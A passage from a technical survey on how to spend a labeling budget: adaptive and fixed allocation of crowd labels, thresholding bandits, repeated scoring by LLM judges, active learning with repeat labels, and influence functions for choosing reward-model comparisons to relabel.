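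σ² = average of (2p_j − 1)²

This is 1 if everyone is always right and 0 if everyone guesses. Their fixed scheme assigns items to annotators at random, with the same number of labels per item. It then estimates the answers and the annotators' reliability in turn, much as EM does. To reduce the error rate to ε, it needs a number of labels per item proportional to

(1/σ²) · log(1/ε)

They also prove that, for the least favorable crowd of a given quality, adaptivity can improve on this by at most a constant factor, even if the buyer picks each batch after seeing all the earlier answers.

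The proofs only loosely constrain the size of the constant. Karger and colleagues estimated σ² at about 0.175 in an experiment on Mechanical Turk. At that quality and a target error rate of 5%, their bounds show only that a fixed scheme needs at least 7 labels per item in the worst case, and that 675 are enough.

A constant-factor saving can still be worthwhile. If p = 0.7 on every item, labeling each item until one answer leads by six takes 14.8 labels per item on average and leaves 0.62% of items wrong. A fixed majority vote needs 35 labels per item to reach about the same error rate. Early stopping therefore saves more than half the labels here, even though all items are equally hard.

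Adaptivity can also save much more than a constant factor with some crowds. Suppose some annotators are perfect and the rest guess. The buyer can give the same large batch to new people until two agree on every item. Two guessers will almost never do that, so the error rate approaches zero as the batches grow, but the method fails if no annotator is perfect.

The limit on adaptivity depends heavily on the assumption that annotators never return. It does not apply to a developer with a permanent team, who can find the best annotators and give them more of the work.

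### When some items are harder

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, allow items to differ. Let q_i be the probability that a perfect annotator says yes to item i. Imperfect annotators follow the reliability model of Chen, Lin and Zhou, with p_j as the reliability. The difficulty of the item is

λ_i = (2q_i − 1)²

A low value means a hard item. The value is 1 if perfect annotators all agree, 0.64 if they split 90–10, 0.25 at 75–25, 0.04 at 60–40 and 0 if they are evenly divided.

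Up to constants, the total number of labels required is

- **Adaptive:** m / (λσ²) · log(1/ε)
- **Fixed:** m / (λ_min σ²) · log(1/ε)

Here m is the number of items, ε is the acceptable share of wrong aggregated labels, and σ² is the quality of the crowd. Item i has difficulty λ_i and needs labels in proportion to 1/λ_i, so a smaller λ_i means a harder item. λ_min is the value for the hardest items, and λ is the harmonic mean of the λ_i, so 1/λ is the average of 1/λ_i. Adaptive allocation can give each item roughly the number of labels it needs, while fixed allocation has to give every item as many as the hardest ones need. Adaptivity therefore saves a factor of λ / λ_min.

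| Mix of items | 1/λ | λ | λ_min | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 1, half at 0.25 | 0.5/1 + 0.5/0.25 = 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 80% at 0.64, 20% at 0.04 | 0.8/0.64 + 0.2/0.04 = 6.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 4 |

In both mixes, the adaptive buyer uses 80% of the labels on the hard items. The saving factor cannot exceed one divided by the share of items at the hardest level, because both buyers need the same number of labels for those items. It is at most 2 if half the items are that hard and at most 5 if a fifth are. If the hardest items make up less than ε of the total, a fixed buyer can get all of them wrong and still meet the target, so λ / λ_min overstates the saving.

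The buyer does not know which items are hard, so Khetan and Oh's scheme finds out in rounds:

1. Buy enough labels on every item to settle the easiest ones.
2. Estimate the answers and the annotators' reliability together. Each item gets a score whose sign gives the answer and whose size gives the confidence.
3. Settle every item whose score passes a threshold, and carry the others forward.
4. Repeat with new labels until few items of that difficulty should remain, then move to the next level, with at least twice as many labels per item.
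5. In the last round, settle everything that is left.

Khetan and Oh tested this on 1,800 simulated items, split equally among difficulty levels 1, 1/4 and 1/16. Thirty percent of the annotators were always right, and the rest guessed. The fixed version needed 360 labels per item to reach an error rate of 0.2%, and the adaptive version needed 180. The formula predicts a slightly larger saving, by a factor of 2.3.

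The simulation is better evidence of a saving than the proofs, because the constants in the proofs give the adaptive scheme a weaker guarantee than a single fixed round in both mixes in the table.

The saving is also smaller at realistic budgets. In the second mix with perfect annotators, 80% of items split 90–10 and 20% split 60–40. Labeling each item until one answer leads by two, up to a limit of five labels, gives 92.2% accuracy with an average of 2.55 labels. Three labels on every item give 90.7%, and five give 93.0%. A fixed allocation could match the adaptive accuracy by giving some items three labels and others five, but it would need an average of 4.33, so the saving factor is 1.7 instead of 4. The same stopping rule has a saving factor of 1.4 when every item has p = 0.7, so most of the benefit comes from early stopping rather than differences in difficulty.

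### Labeling as a thresholding bandit

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a buyer repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees a noisy reward from it. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, ask which arms have an average reward above a given threshold. Labeling fits this description if each item is an arm, a yes counts as +1, a no as −1, and the threshold is zero.

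Their algorithm, APT, labels every item once and then always labels the item with the lowest score:

score = √n · (|average label| + b)

Here n is the number of labels the item has, and b is a tolerance. The buyer accepts errors on items whose true average is within b of zero. Since the average label is the lead divided by n, the score equals

lead / √n + b√n

Abraham and colleagues stop labeling an item when this same quantity reaches a constant C, while APT uses it to compare items.

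With b = 0, a tied item scores zero and always gets the next label, however many it already has. With b = 0.25, a 10–10 tie scores 1.12, so it ranks behind a 2–1 vote (1.01) but ahead of a single vote (1.25).

Locatelli and colleagues prove a bound for a fixed budget of T labels on m items. The probability of getting at least one item outside the tolerance band wrong is at most

exp( −T / (64H) + 2 log((log T + 1) · m) )

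where H = Σ 1 / (|μ_i| + b)² and μ_i is the true average label of item i. They also prove that no policy can do much better, apart from the constants and the logarithmic term.

With perfect annotators and b = 0, μ_i is 2q_i − 1, so H is the sum of 1/λ_i, or m/λ. The same quantity appears in Khetan and Oh's adaptive law. With imperfect annotators, H rises to m/λ divided by the square of the average of 2p_j − 1. If 30% of annotators are perfect and the rest guess, H is m / (0.09λ). Khetan and Oh's law has m / (0.3λ) because their scheme gives less weight to the guessers.

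The bound helps explain what determines the number of labels needed, but it isn't useful for setting a budget. For 1,000 items in the second mix, H is 6,250, and the bound falls below 1 only at about 7.8 million labels.

APT also treats every item separately. *LinearAPT* (2024) extends the approach to linear bandits, where arms share features and a label on one can inform the estimates for others. The smallest error achievable at a fixed budget was still an open question in that setting.

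### When to abandon near-ties

Both budget laws fail when items can be arbitrarily close to an even split. If every value of q_i from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average of 1/λ_i is infinite. No finite budget is then enough to settle every item, so a sensible buyer has to leave some unsettled.

Which items to set aside depends on the objective. The bound for APT concerns the probability of making any error, and a single item with a 50.1–49.9 split keeps that probability high at almost any budget. Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, instead minimize the expected number of wrong items. Chen, Lin and Zhou had similarly suggested, when they introduced the optimistic knowledge gradient, that buyers on a limited budget set aside the few most ambiguous items.

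Let Δ_i be the distance between an item's yes share and 0.5. After x_i labels, the probability of a wrong majority is at most 2 exp(−2x_iΔ_i²). If the buyer knew every Δ_i, the allocation that minimizes the sum of these bounds would be

x_i = max( (Φ − ln(1/Δ_i)) / Δ_i², 0 )

where Φ is a constant that makes the labels add up to the budget. Any item with Δ_i below e^(−Φ) gets no labels. The table applies the formula to a dataset with equal numbers of items at six levels of difficulty.

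| True split | Average budget of 4 labels | Average budget of 11 labels | Average budget of 68 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| 80–20 | 9 | 14 | 26 |
| 70–30 | 10 | 22 | 47 |
| 60–40 | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| 55–45 | 0 | 0 | 202 |
| 52–48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Harder items get more labels up to a point, and then none. As the budget grows, that point moves closer to an even split.

The formula stops the labeling of 60–40 items too early, because the bound greatly overstates the error that remains after a few votes. Going from one label to three raises accuracy half as much on a 60–40 item as on an 80–20 item, but only about a tenth as much on a 52–48 item. Repeats can therefore be worthwhile on a 60–40 item even when the budget is small, though they rarely are on a 52–48 item.

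Since nobody knows Δ_i in advance, Tao and colleagues propose an algorithm, LSA, that labels the item with the lowest value of

α · n · (observed distance from 0.5)² + 0.5 ln n

The experiments used α = 1.35. The logarithm raises a tied item's score as its labels accumulate, so LSA moves on to other items. LSA labels an item with two matching votes before one tied at 4–4, whereas the optimistic knowledge gradient keeps labeling tied items for much longer.

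In simulations with 10 or 20 items, LSA made fewer errors than uniform labeling, APT and the optimistic knowledge gradient at almost every budget. Its advantage was small when few items were close to an even split, and the difference from a well-tuned APT was not always statistically significant. But APT's best tolerance changed with the budget and the items, whereas LSA used the same α throughout. Tao and colleagues prove that uniform labeling can need a budget larger by a factor proportional to the number of items, for example when one item is much harder than the others.

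The analysis so far counts every wrong item equally. If an error on item i instead has weight v_i, Φ becomes Φ + ½ ln v_i in the same calculation. An item with four times the usual weight should keep receiving labels until its distance from an even split is half the usual cutoff. Since near-ties matter little to a reward model, its developer should stop labeling them sooner.

### What the buyer has to know

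Khetan and Oh's scheme needs the crowd's quality and a rough distribution of item difficulties before it starts. Their theorem also assumes that the buyer knows the exact average difficulty of the remaining items after each round. The simulations used an estimate instead, apparently with little loss in performance.

The distribution of difficulties is hard to learn from a small pilot. Two perfect annotators agree on an item with probability (1 + λ_i)/2, so the agreement rate gives only the ordinary average of λ_i. In the mix of 90–10 and 60–40 items, they agree 76% of the time. They would also agree 76% of the time if every item split 86–14, but then λ would equal λ_min and there would be no savings from unequal difficulty.

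A third label does not help, because the chance that all three agree is (1 + 3λ_i)/4, so the share of items with full agreement depends only on the average λ_i. Telling a mixed dataset from one whose items are all equally hard takes at least four labels per item. With four, 10.8% of items in the mixed dataset would end in a 2–2 tie, compared with 8.6% if all items were equally hard. Detecting that difference reliably would take at least roughly 800 items, or 3,200 labels. A buyer with a smaller pilot can use a stopping rule with a cap, which doesn't require knowing the distribution of difficulty.

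The theory also requires annotators to be right more often than wrong on average. A crowd that always reverses the correct answer has σ² = 1, the same as a perfect crowd, and collecting more votes will not reveal the problem. The errors must be independent as well, because correlated errors can make extra labels far less informative than the formulas imply.

### Repeated scores from AI judges

Recent bandit work on repeated labels concerns language models that score responses, since they often give the same response different scores when asked again. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, estimate each response's average score from repeated queries and try to minimize the largest error on any response. If the score variances σ_i² were known, the best rule would be to query the response with the largest σ_i² / n_i, where n_i is the number of times response i has been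 queried. This gives each response a number of queries proportional to its variance. Because the variances are unknown in practice, their algorithm first queries every response equally often, then applies the rule with an upper estimate of each variance.

The experiments simulated new queries by drawing from 30 scores per response, collected from each of two small models for 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, the largest error was 0.265 after 50,000 adaptive queries, compared with 0.413 after 50,000 evenly spread queries and 0.291 after 100,000 evenly spread queries.

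Saha and colleagues conclude that their method cuts the number of queries by about half. Their table supports this in four of the eight combinations of model and attribute. In the other four, the error after 50,000 adaptive queries was 6% to 22% larger than after 100,000 uniform ones. The adaptive method still beat uniform allocation at the same budget in all eight. However, it needed about 20 queries per response before it could start adapting, and a poor choice of one setting eliminated nearly all of its advantage at 50,000 queries.

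This objective allocates the most queries to the noisiest responses, which is the opposite of abandoning near-ties. That makes sense when every score has to be accurate, but less so when the buyer only wants to know which of two responses is better. A noisy score may not affect the answer if the gap between the two scores is wide, and may not be worth refining if the gap is tiny.

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices. For each response, the best judge has the lowest product of cost and variance. A judge that costs 0.1 cents with a variance of 4 (a product of 0.4) is therefore better value than one that costs 1 cent with a variance of 0.5 (a product of 0.5).

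How much to spend on each response again depends on the objective. Minimizing the largest error requires spending in proportion to cost times variance. Minimizing the total squared error requires spending in proportion to the square root of that product, so a response with four times the variance gets only twice the money. Lee and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better when the budget is large.

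Their rule assumes every judge's average score is correct. At the prices in *Balancing the Budget*, a human label costs about 600 times as much as one from GPT-4o. The rule would therefore buy the human label only if the model's scores had more than about 600 times the variance of the human's, however biased the model was. In their own tests with three judges on HelpSteer2, the error leveled off well above zero, possibly because the judges' average scores differed from the consensus scores used as the truth. Lowering a judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, would make repeated scores agree more closely but wouldn't remove this bias.

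## Combining repeat labels with active selection of new items

The allocation rules described so far mostly divide labels among a fixed list of items. In active learning, a model trained on the existing labels picks which unlabeled item to label next, and normally never returns to an old one. A developer with a large pool of comparisons would like to choose among all labeled and unlabeled items at each step. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) named this problem in *Re-Active Learning* and showed that standard active-learning rules perform badly on it.

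### Why uncertainty sampling gets stuck

Uncertainty sampling selects the item for which the current model's prediction is most uncertain. If labeled items remain eligible, it can select the same one forever. Suppose the most uncertain item already has two votes for A, and the next annotator also chooses A. The majority label doesn't change, so neither do the training data or the retrained model. The item is still the most uncertain, so it gets the next label too, while the unlabeled items get none.

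Wrong votes rarely end the loop by chance. If annotators are right 75% of the time and the correct answer leads by three votes, the chance that later votes ever produce a tie is (0.25/0.75)³, or about 4%. Lin and colleagues found that such loops were common, and left the rule out of their charts because it performed so poorly.

A reward model trained on every vote changes slightly with each label, so it can't loop in quite this way. But it can still get stuck on a comparison that divides people evenly, because the correct prediction is 0.5 and more votes won't make that prediction more certain.

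One remedy is to add the uncertainty that remains in the votes themselves:

score = (1 − α) · model entropy + α · label entropy

Suppose an old item has a 2–0 vote and a model entropy of 0.95, and an unlabeled item has a model entropy of 0.90. With α = 0, only model entropy counts, so the buyer relabels the old item. At p = 0.75, a 2–0 majority is right with probability 0.9, so the old item's label entropy is 0.47, while the unlabeled item has the maximum of 1. With α = 0.1, the old item scores 0.902 and the unlabeled item scores 0.910, so the buyer labels the new item instead.

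A large α causes the opposite problem. Lin and colleagues prove that when α is above some value, the rule never relabels an item, just like ordinary active learning. In their simulations with 90 features, an α of 0.1 worked best of the five values tested, but the best value changed with the number of features and was hard to predict.

Expected error reduction, another standard method, estimates how much each possible label would lower the model's error. It can also get stuck relabeling the same item. One more label on an item with a clear majority would not change the majority, so its estimated gain is zero. If the estimated gain is slightly negative for every unlabeled item, which Lin and colleagues say is common, this useless label ranks highest and the method keeps requesting it.

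### How impact sampling works

Impact sampling, the alternative that Lin and colleagues propose, looks for the label that could change the model's predictions most. The buyer scores each candidate item as follows:

1. Train the model on the current aggregated labels and record its predictions on a sample of items.
2. Retrain it once as if the candidate's aggregated label were A, and once as if it were B.
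3. For each retrained model, calculate the share of predictions that changed.
4. If the assumed label contradicts the current majority, divide that share by the number of new votes needed to reverse the majority.
5. Use the larger of the two results as the score.

The division in step 4 keeps the rule from looking only one label ahead. Such a rule would give an item with a 2–0 majority a score of zero, even if its label were wrong and important, because no single vote can reverse that majority. Step 5 uses the larger result, as the optimistic knowledge gradient does, because an average weighted by probability depends on the model's own estimates. A model trained on noisy labels may wrongly assign a very low probability to the most useful answer.

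The table shows the scores for an item for which reversing the label would change 9% of predictions, assuming that a tie leaves the aggregated label unchanged.

| Votes | New votes needed to reverse | Impact score | Chance the majority is wrong (p = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 2 | 4.5% | 25% |
| 2–0 | 3 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 3–0 | 4 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 5–0 | 6 | 1.5% | 0.4% |

An unlabeled item that could change 4% of predictions would rank between the 1–0 and 2–0 items. The score falls much more slowly than the chance of an error, so a very influential item can still receive more labels than necessary.

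Lin and colleagues tested the method on random clusters of points, with labels that were right 75% of the time and a budget of 1,000 labels. They trained logistic regression and averaged the results over 250 random datasets. To save time, they scored only seven candidates at each step, including the most uncertain labeled item and the most uncertain unlabeled one. With 90 features, impact sampling was significantly more accurate than every alternative they tried. Results were similar with 30 to 70 features, but with 10 features all the methods were about equally accurate.

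A simpler version scored only two candidates, the most uncertain labeled item and the most uncertain unlabeled one. It also beat uncertainty sampling without repeats. Both methods choose new items by the same rule, so the advantage probably came from the repeat labels.

Results with human labels were mixed. Impact sampling made a significant gain on 2,000 sentences, each labeled by ten crowdworkers for whether it said where someone was born, but not on 3,937 galaxy images from the volunteer project Galaxy Zoo. The sentences had 1,013 features and the galaxies had 62, which fits the same researchers' 2014 finding that repeats help logistic regression most when there are many features. But the simulated clusters showed gains with as few as 30 features, so the number of features can't be the whole explanation.

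The main drawback is the time spent retraining. Choosing 1,000 labels for the sentences took over seven hours, or about 26 seconds per choice, roughly as long as a person needs to label a sentence. Uncertainty sampling took about 210 seconds to choose all 1,000. Scoring seven candidates can take 15 training runs for every label, which is impractical for a reward model with billions of parameters. A developer would have to estimate the changes without retraining, for example with influence functions.

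### ActiveLab's cheaper score

*ActiveLab* needs only one round of training per batch. Goh and Mueller buy one label for each of the items with the lowest scores, using the weighted average described earlier. For a labeled item,

score = (w_M · m + w̄ / K + Σ w_j · a_j) / (w_M + w̄ + Σ w_j)

Here m is the model's cross-validated probability for the current consensus, a_j is the probability implied by annotator j's vote, and K is the number of classes. The weights w_M and w_j reflect how much to trust the model and each annotator, and w̄ is the average annotator's weight. For an unlabeled item, the sums over annotators are zero and m is the model's highest predicted class probability.

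An annotator's weight is

w_j = 1 − (1 − g_j) / (1 − A)

where g_j is how often the annotator agrees with others on shared items, and A is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. For preference comparisons in random order, A is about 0.5. Someone who agrees with others 80% of the time then gets a weight of 0.6, someone at 60% gets 0.2, and someone at 50% gets nothing. The buyer can't calculate these weights from single labels alone, so some items need several labels from the start.

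The constant 1/K lowers the scores of items with few labels. Suppose there are two classes, all weights are equal, the model is undecided, and a typical annotator agrees with the consensus 80% of the time. An unlabeled item scores 0.50. With one, two and three matching votes, the score rises to 0.60, 0.65 and 0.68, so the buyer soon moves on to other items. An item whose votes stay evenly split remains near 0.50, and the buyer may keep buying labels for it, which is why we advised capping the labels per comparison earlier.

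Goh and Mueller tested when repeats are worthwhile, using sensor readings from a robot that can move in four directions. They started with 500 labeled and 1,500 unlabeled items, and bought 100 labels per round from simulated annotators. One method used the entropy of the model's predictions to choose only new items, while *ActiveLab* could also choose items that already had labels. *ActiveLab* did as well or better at every noise level, and its advantage was larger when annotators made more errors. Goh and Mueller conclude that repeats appear vital when over 20% of labels are wrong. For preference labels, p is probably between 0.7 and 0.9, so their error rates fall on both sides of that level.

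They present this as contrary to the 2014 finding that repeat labels often aren't worthwhile. But they used an ensemble of decision trees, a flexible kind of classifier for which the 2014 study also favored repeats. Their labeling errors also fell on items at random, which makes repeats more useful.

### Does active selection magnify label errors?

In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Al Forhad and Shi report that active learning, which here meant choosing uncertain images, worked better than random selection when the labels were clean but worse when a moderate share of them were wrong. They then moved 20% of the budget from labeling new images to relabeling randomly chosen old ones. This barely changed the results when the new images were also chosen at random, but it clearly improved active learning.

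Their targeted version, described earlier, did even better. They tested it on handwritten digits, clothing, small color photographs and medical images, mainly with 30% of labels wrong, and also tested error rates of 10% and 50% on the digits. On the clothing images it reached 74% accuracy, compared with 69% for random relabeling. The most useful comparison for a buyer is on digits with systematic errors, because it also covers spending the whole budget on new items.

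| Use of the budget | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| New items only | 70.1% |
| Some random repeats | 74.2% |
| Some repeats chosen by *ActiveLab* | 83.7% |
| Some repeats chosen by *Deep Active Re-Labeling* | 84.9% |

The accuracy of random relabeling fell by three points over the last 15 rounds, so a one-point lead over *ActiveLab* means little. The gap of almost 15 points between targeted repeats and no repeats is more convincing, but it may not hold for reward models. An accuracy of only 47% on the color photographs suggests that the networks had no pretraining, and Bernhardt and colleagues found that pretraining reduces the benefit of relabeling.

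Active selection could magnify errors in two ways. It may collect more wrong labels, because items that are hard for the model are also hard for people, or each wrong label may do more harm, because it lies close to the boundary between classes. Al Forhad and Shi flipped labels at the same rate everywhere in their main experiments, so their results suggest that each wrong label does more harm.

Uy separated the two effects, using logistic regression and 100 random splits of each of three datasets. With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by an average of 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. With up to 30% of labels wrong, it never did worse than random sampling on average. Among runs with about the same number of wrong labels, errors concentrated near the boundary did no detectable extra harm. However, Uy's runs began with 20 correct labels, while Al Forhad and Shi's initial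 labels were as noisy as the rest. Al Forhad and Shi's networks could also memorize errors more easily than logistic regression.

*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) simulated annotators who make more mistakes on items the model is unsure about. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for three ways of spending the same budget. In the last column, every annotator labels each chosen item and the majority label is used.

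| Dataset | Random items, one label each | Uncertain items, one label each | Uncertain items, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.404 | 0.364 | 0.309 |
| Radar signals | 0.907 | 0.915 | 0.891 |
| Sonar signals | 0.718 | 0.706 | 0.711 |
| Spam | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.923 |
| Forest types | 0.396 | 0.388 | 0.438 |

Random selection beat uncertainty sampling on four of the five datasets. The paper's text says all five, but its figures for the radar data show that uncertainty sampling did better there. Majority voting improved uncertainty sampling on three of the five, including the two largest.

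The simulation's design largely produces this result. A label was wrong whenever the model's entropy multiplied by the annotator's error rate (one minus accuracy) reached 0.2. An annotator with an accuracy above 0.8 was therefore always right, and one at 0.7 was always wrong once the entropy passed 0.67. Ahadi and colleagues' own method gives the most uncertain items to the most accurate annotators and skips items whose predicted error is above a limit. It scored highest on four datasets, but they set the limit at the same 0.2, so the method could avoid almost every wrong label.

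Label noise doesn't always hurt active selection. In another test on the robot data, with 15% of labels wrong and no repeats allowed, Goh and Mueller found that uncertainty sampling clearly beat random selection. For preference data, *RLTHF* (2025) reports that wrong labels in two public datasets were mixed in with the hard comparisons that its method tends to select, and could spread through later rounds. The researchers avoided the problem by flipping the 20% to 25% of labels that contradicted their model and treating the resulting labels as correct, so their main experiments don't show how much damage the original errors would have done.

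### Asking the same person again

Al Forhad and Shi argue that a buyer can get repeats from the same annotator because asking one person repeatedly is equivalent to asking several. Their reason is that an annotator who is wrong 30% of the time has the same average error rate as an equal mix of two people who are wrong 20% and 40% of the time.

The benefit of repeat labels depends on how often they are wrong together. If a person answers a two-way question wrongly 30% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong 21.6% of the time. If the person always gives the same answer, the error rate stays at 30%. If the person would misjudge 15% of items every time, repeats cannot bring the error rate below 15%.

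The paper's formula also overstates the benefit of repeats. It uses a Poisson distribution, which gives a 0.3% chance of an error after three relabels when the error rate is 30%. Even if errors were fully independent, all three labels would be wrong 2.7% of the time.

Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, assume the opposite, that an annotator will probably repeat a mistake. When their filter flags a label as suspect, they label a similar new item instead of relabeling the flagged one. This improved several selection methods on image datasets, but they did not compare it with repeat labels, which they accept may be useful when several annotators are available. For preference data, the equivalent of a similar new item might be another pair of responses to the same prompt, which is easy to generate.

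People's errors seem to be partly random, as the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes people who rated the same response twice in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI responses. One person gave ratings of 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt, so at least one of the ratings was probably careless. These were selected cases of inconsistency, so they don't show how common such errors are.

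Neither source measures whether annotators agree with their own earlier answers more often than with other people's answers to the same comparisons. A buyer can measure this in a pilot. If annotators agree with themselves 80% of the time but with one another only 70% of the time, some of their errors or tastes are stable, and a label from someone else is better evidence of what most people prefer than a repeat from the same person.

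### Tests on preference data

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a selection rule to choose between repeat labels and new comparisons on human preference data. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) comes closest. Its method counts the budget in labels and can select the same pair of responses again, but only for a different objective, so it never collects a second label on the same question. Its labels also come from reward models rather than people.

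Other recent work doesn't include repeat labels. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) divides a fixed labeling budget among pairs but doesn't study label noise. Zhao and Jun found that their active method predicted preferences better than several alternatives on Anthropic's dataset, but each pair in that dataset had one fixed label, so asking again would have added no information.

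It is also unclear how much active selection of new comparisons helps. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Models with up to 7 billion parameters generated new responses during training, and AI judges labeled the pairs. Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection and made each cycle take about 20 times as long, but it did prevent some failures. When Oh and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model to be harmless, random selection lowered its benchmark accuracy by 10 to 12 points on average with two of the judges, while active selection left it almost unchanged.

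*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports matching or beating static methods of choosing responses with as little as one sixth of the annotated data. Its new selection rules favor pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, which people should also find easier to label correctly. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used real crowd labels comparing behavior in simulated control tasks. It found that no active method beat its own version with random selection, although none of the methods learned those labels well.

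With such mixed evidence, a developer could reasonably choose new comparisons at random and use a score only to choose repeats.

### What to watch in the logs

Loops and starvation are easy to detect if the log records each item's votes and aggregated label before and after every purchase.

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The same items return in every batch and their majorities never change | The score ignores vote counts | Add label uncertainty to the score |
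| The same items return and their votes stay close to even | People disagree about the answer | Stop at the cap and keep the vote share |
| The number of labels grows but the number of different items doesn't | Repeats are starving new items | Reserve part of each batch for new items |
| No item gets a second label, although the model contradicts many first labels | New items are starving repeats | Reserve part of each batch for repeats |
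| Second labels on selected items disagree with the first no more often than on random items | The score isn't finding errors | Stop buying targeted repeats |

Checking the last pattern requires repeat labels on some randomly chosen items. At p = 0.8, two labels on a random item disagree 32% of the time. With 200 random and 200 targeted repeats, a difference of ten percentage points or more between the two disagreement rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

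The limits recommended earlier, one label per item in each round and three to five in total, prevent most of these problems. The share of the budget that goes to repeats also needs a limit. Al Forhad and Shi used 20% in their first test, and the best split Chen and colleagues found on sentiment data was one third repeats. If 2,000 of 10,000 labels are repeats and each comparison gets at most three labels, two of them repeats, the repeats have to cover at least 1,000 different comparisons.

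## Using influence scores to pick reward-model comparisons for relabeling

An influence function avoids the retraining that makes impact sampling too slow for a reward model, because it estimates the effect of each comparison from a single trained model. A buyer could use it like this:

1. Buy one label for every comparison and train a reward model on them.
2. Collect a small validation set with similar prompts and responses, and have several careful annotators label it.
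3. Estimate how much each training comparison raises or lowers the loss on the validation set, and sort the comparisons by that score.
4. Send the top of the list to new annotators who can't see the first label, mixed with some randomly chosen comparisons. Buy a third label wherever the second contradicts the first.
5. Combine the votes, retrain and score again. Stop when annotators overturn high-scoring labels no more often than random ones.

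No published experiment appears to have run this whole loop with paid annotators. The evidence covers separate parts of it, mostly the scoring.

### The influence of one comparison

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea from statistics to modern machine learning. Training finds the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over n comparisons. Suppose one comparison z gets a little extra weight ε, so the minimum moves by Δ. The slope at the new minimum must be zero, which to a first approximation means

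0 = HΔ + ε ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Solving for the shift gives Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z). If V is the validation loss, the shift changes it by ∇V · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z:

influence(z) = −∇Vᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive influence means extra weight on z raises the validation loss, so the label looks harmful. A negative influence means the label looks helpful. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so it changes the validation loss by −influence(z) / n.

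For a reward model, let d be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and let g = σ(d) be the probability that the model gives to the label. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is −(1 − g)∇d, so

influence(z) = (1 − g) · ∇Vᵀ H⁻¹ ∇d

The factor 1 − g is large when the model assigns the label a low probability. Moving the parameters along ∇d widens the gap in favor of the chosen response, and ∇V shows whether that move helps or hurts on the validation set. H⁻¹ raises a comparison's influence when few other comparisons constrain the model in the same direction.

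Reversing a comparison's label lowers the validation loss by ∇Vᵀ H⁻¹ ∇d / n, so the comparison's influence is proportional to 1 − g times the reduction from reversing its label. If 1 − g is a fair estimate of the chance that the label is wrong, sorting comparisons by influence is the same as sorting them by the expected gain from correcting their labels.

If a reward model is trained on 10,000 comparisons that differ only in length, by one unit each, and annotators chose the longer response 60% of the time, the model gives the longer response a probability of 0.6. Suppose a trusted validation comparison favors the shorter response. Each training label for a longer response then has an influence of 1.0, and each label for a shorter response has an influence of −1.5. Removing a label for a longer response lowers the validation loss by 0.0001, and reversing it lowers the loss by 0.00025. If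 only 1,000 of the 10,000 comparisons differed in length, these influences and loss changes would all be ten times as large.

The size of an influence score measures how much a comparison affects the model's loss, and its sign shows whether the comparison raises or lowers that loss. In one experiment, Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels on 4,147 emails and ranked the emails by how strongly each one affected the model's loss on that same email, which requires no validation set. Checking emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest training loss or checking at random. But a correct label on an unusual item also has a large effect on the loss for that item. For example, the only comparison in Icelandic may strongly affect the model's Icelandic, but a second label would usually confirm the first. A buyer looking for errors should therefore rank comparisons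 by harm to the validation set, leaving those with large negative scores at the bottom of the list.

### Making it affordable for a large model

Min and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter reward models with low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. Training adjusted only about 42 million parameters, but the Hessian for these would still fill about 7 petabytes.

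Koh and Liang avoid storing the Hessian by solving for H⁻¹∇V with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of the Hessian with vectors. Each product takes about as much compute as an ordinary gradient. When the model has not fully converged, they add a small constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal, which is known as damping.

Min and colleagues use a cheaper approximation called DataInf:

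H⁻¹ ≈ (1 / nλ) Σ ( I − v vᵀ / (λ + vᵀv) )

where v is the gradient of one training comparison, I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over all comparisons. Each term is the exact inverse of a simple matrix, λI + v vᵀ. DataInf averages these inverses, whereas the correct calculation would invert the average. With the numbers 1 and 3, the average of the inverses is 0.67 and the inverse of the average is 0.5. The benefit is that the influence now depends only on dot products between gradients.

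Those gradients are still large. One takes 160 MB, so 100,000 comparisons would need 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compress each gradient in three steps:

- Shuffle its entries, using the same order for every gradient.
- Multiply each entry by +1 or −1, again using the same random signs every time.
- Split the result into 65,536 bins of about 640 entries and add up each bin.

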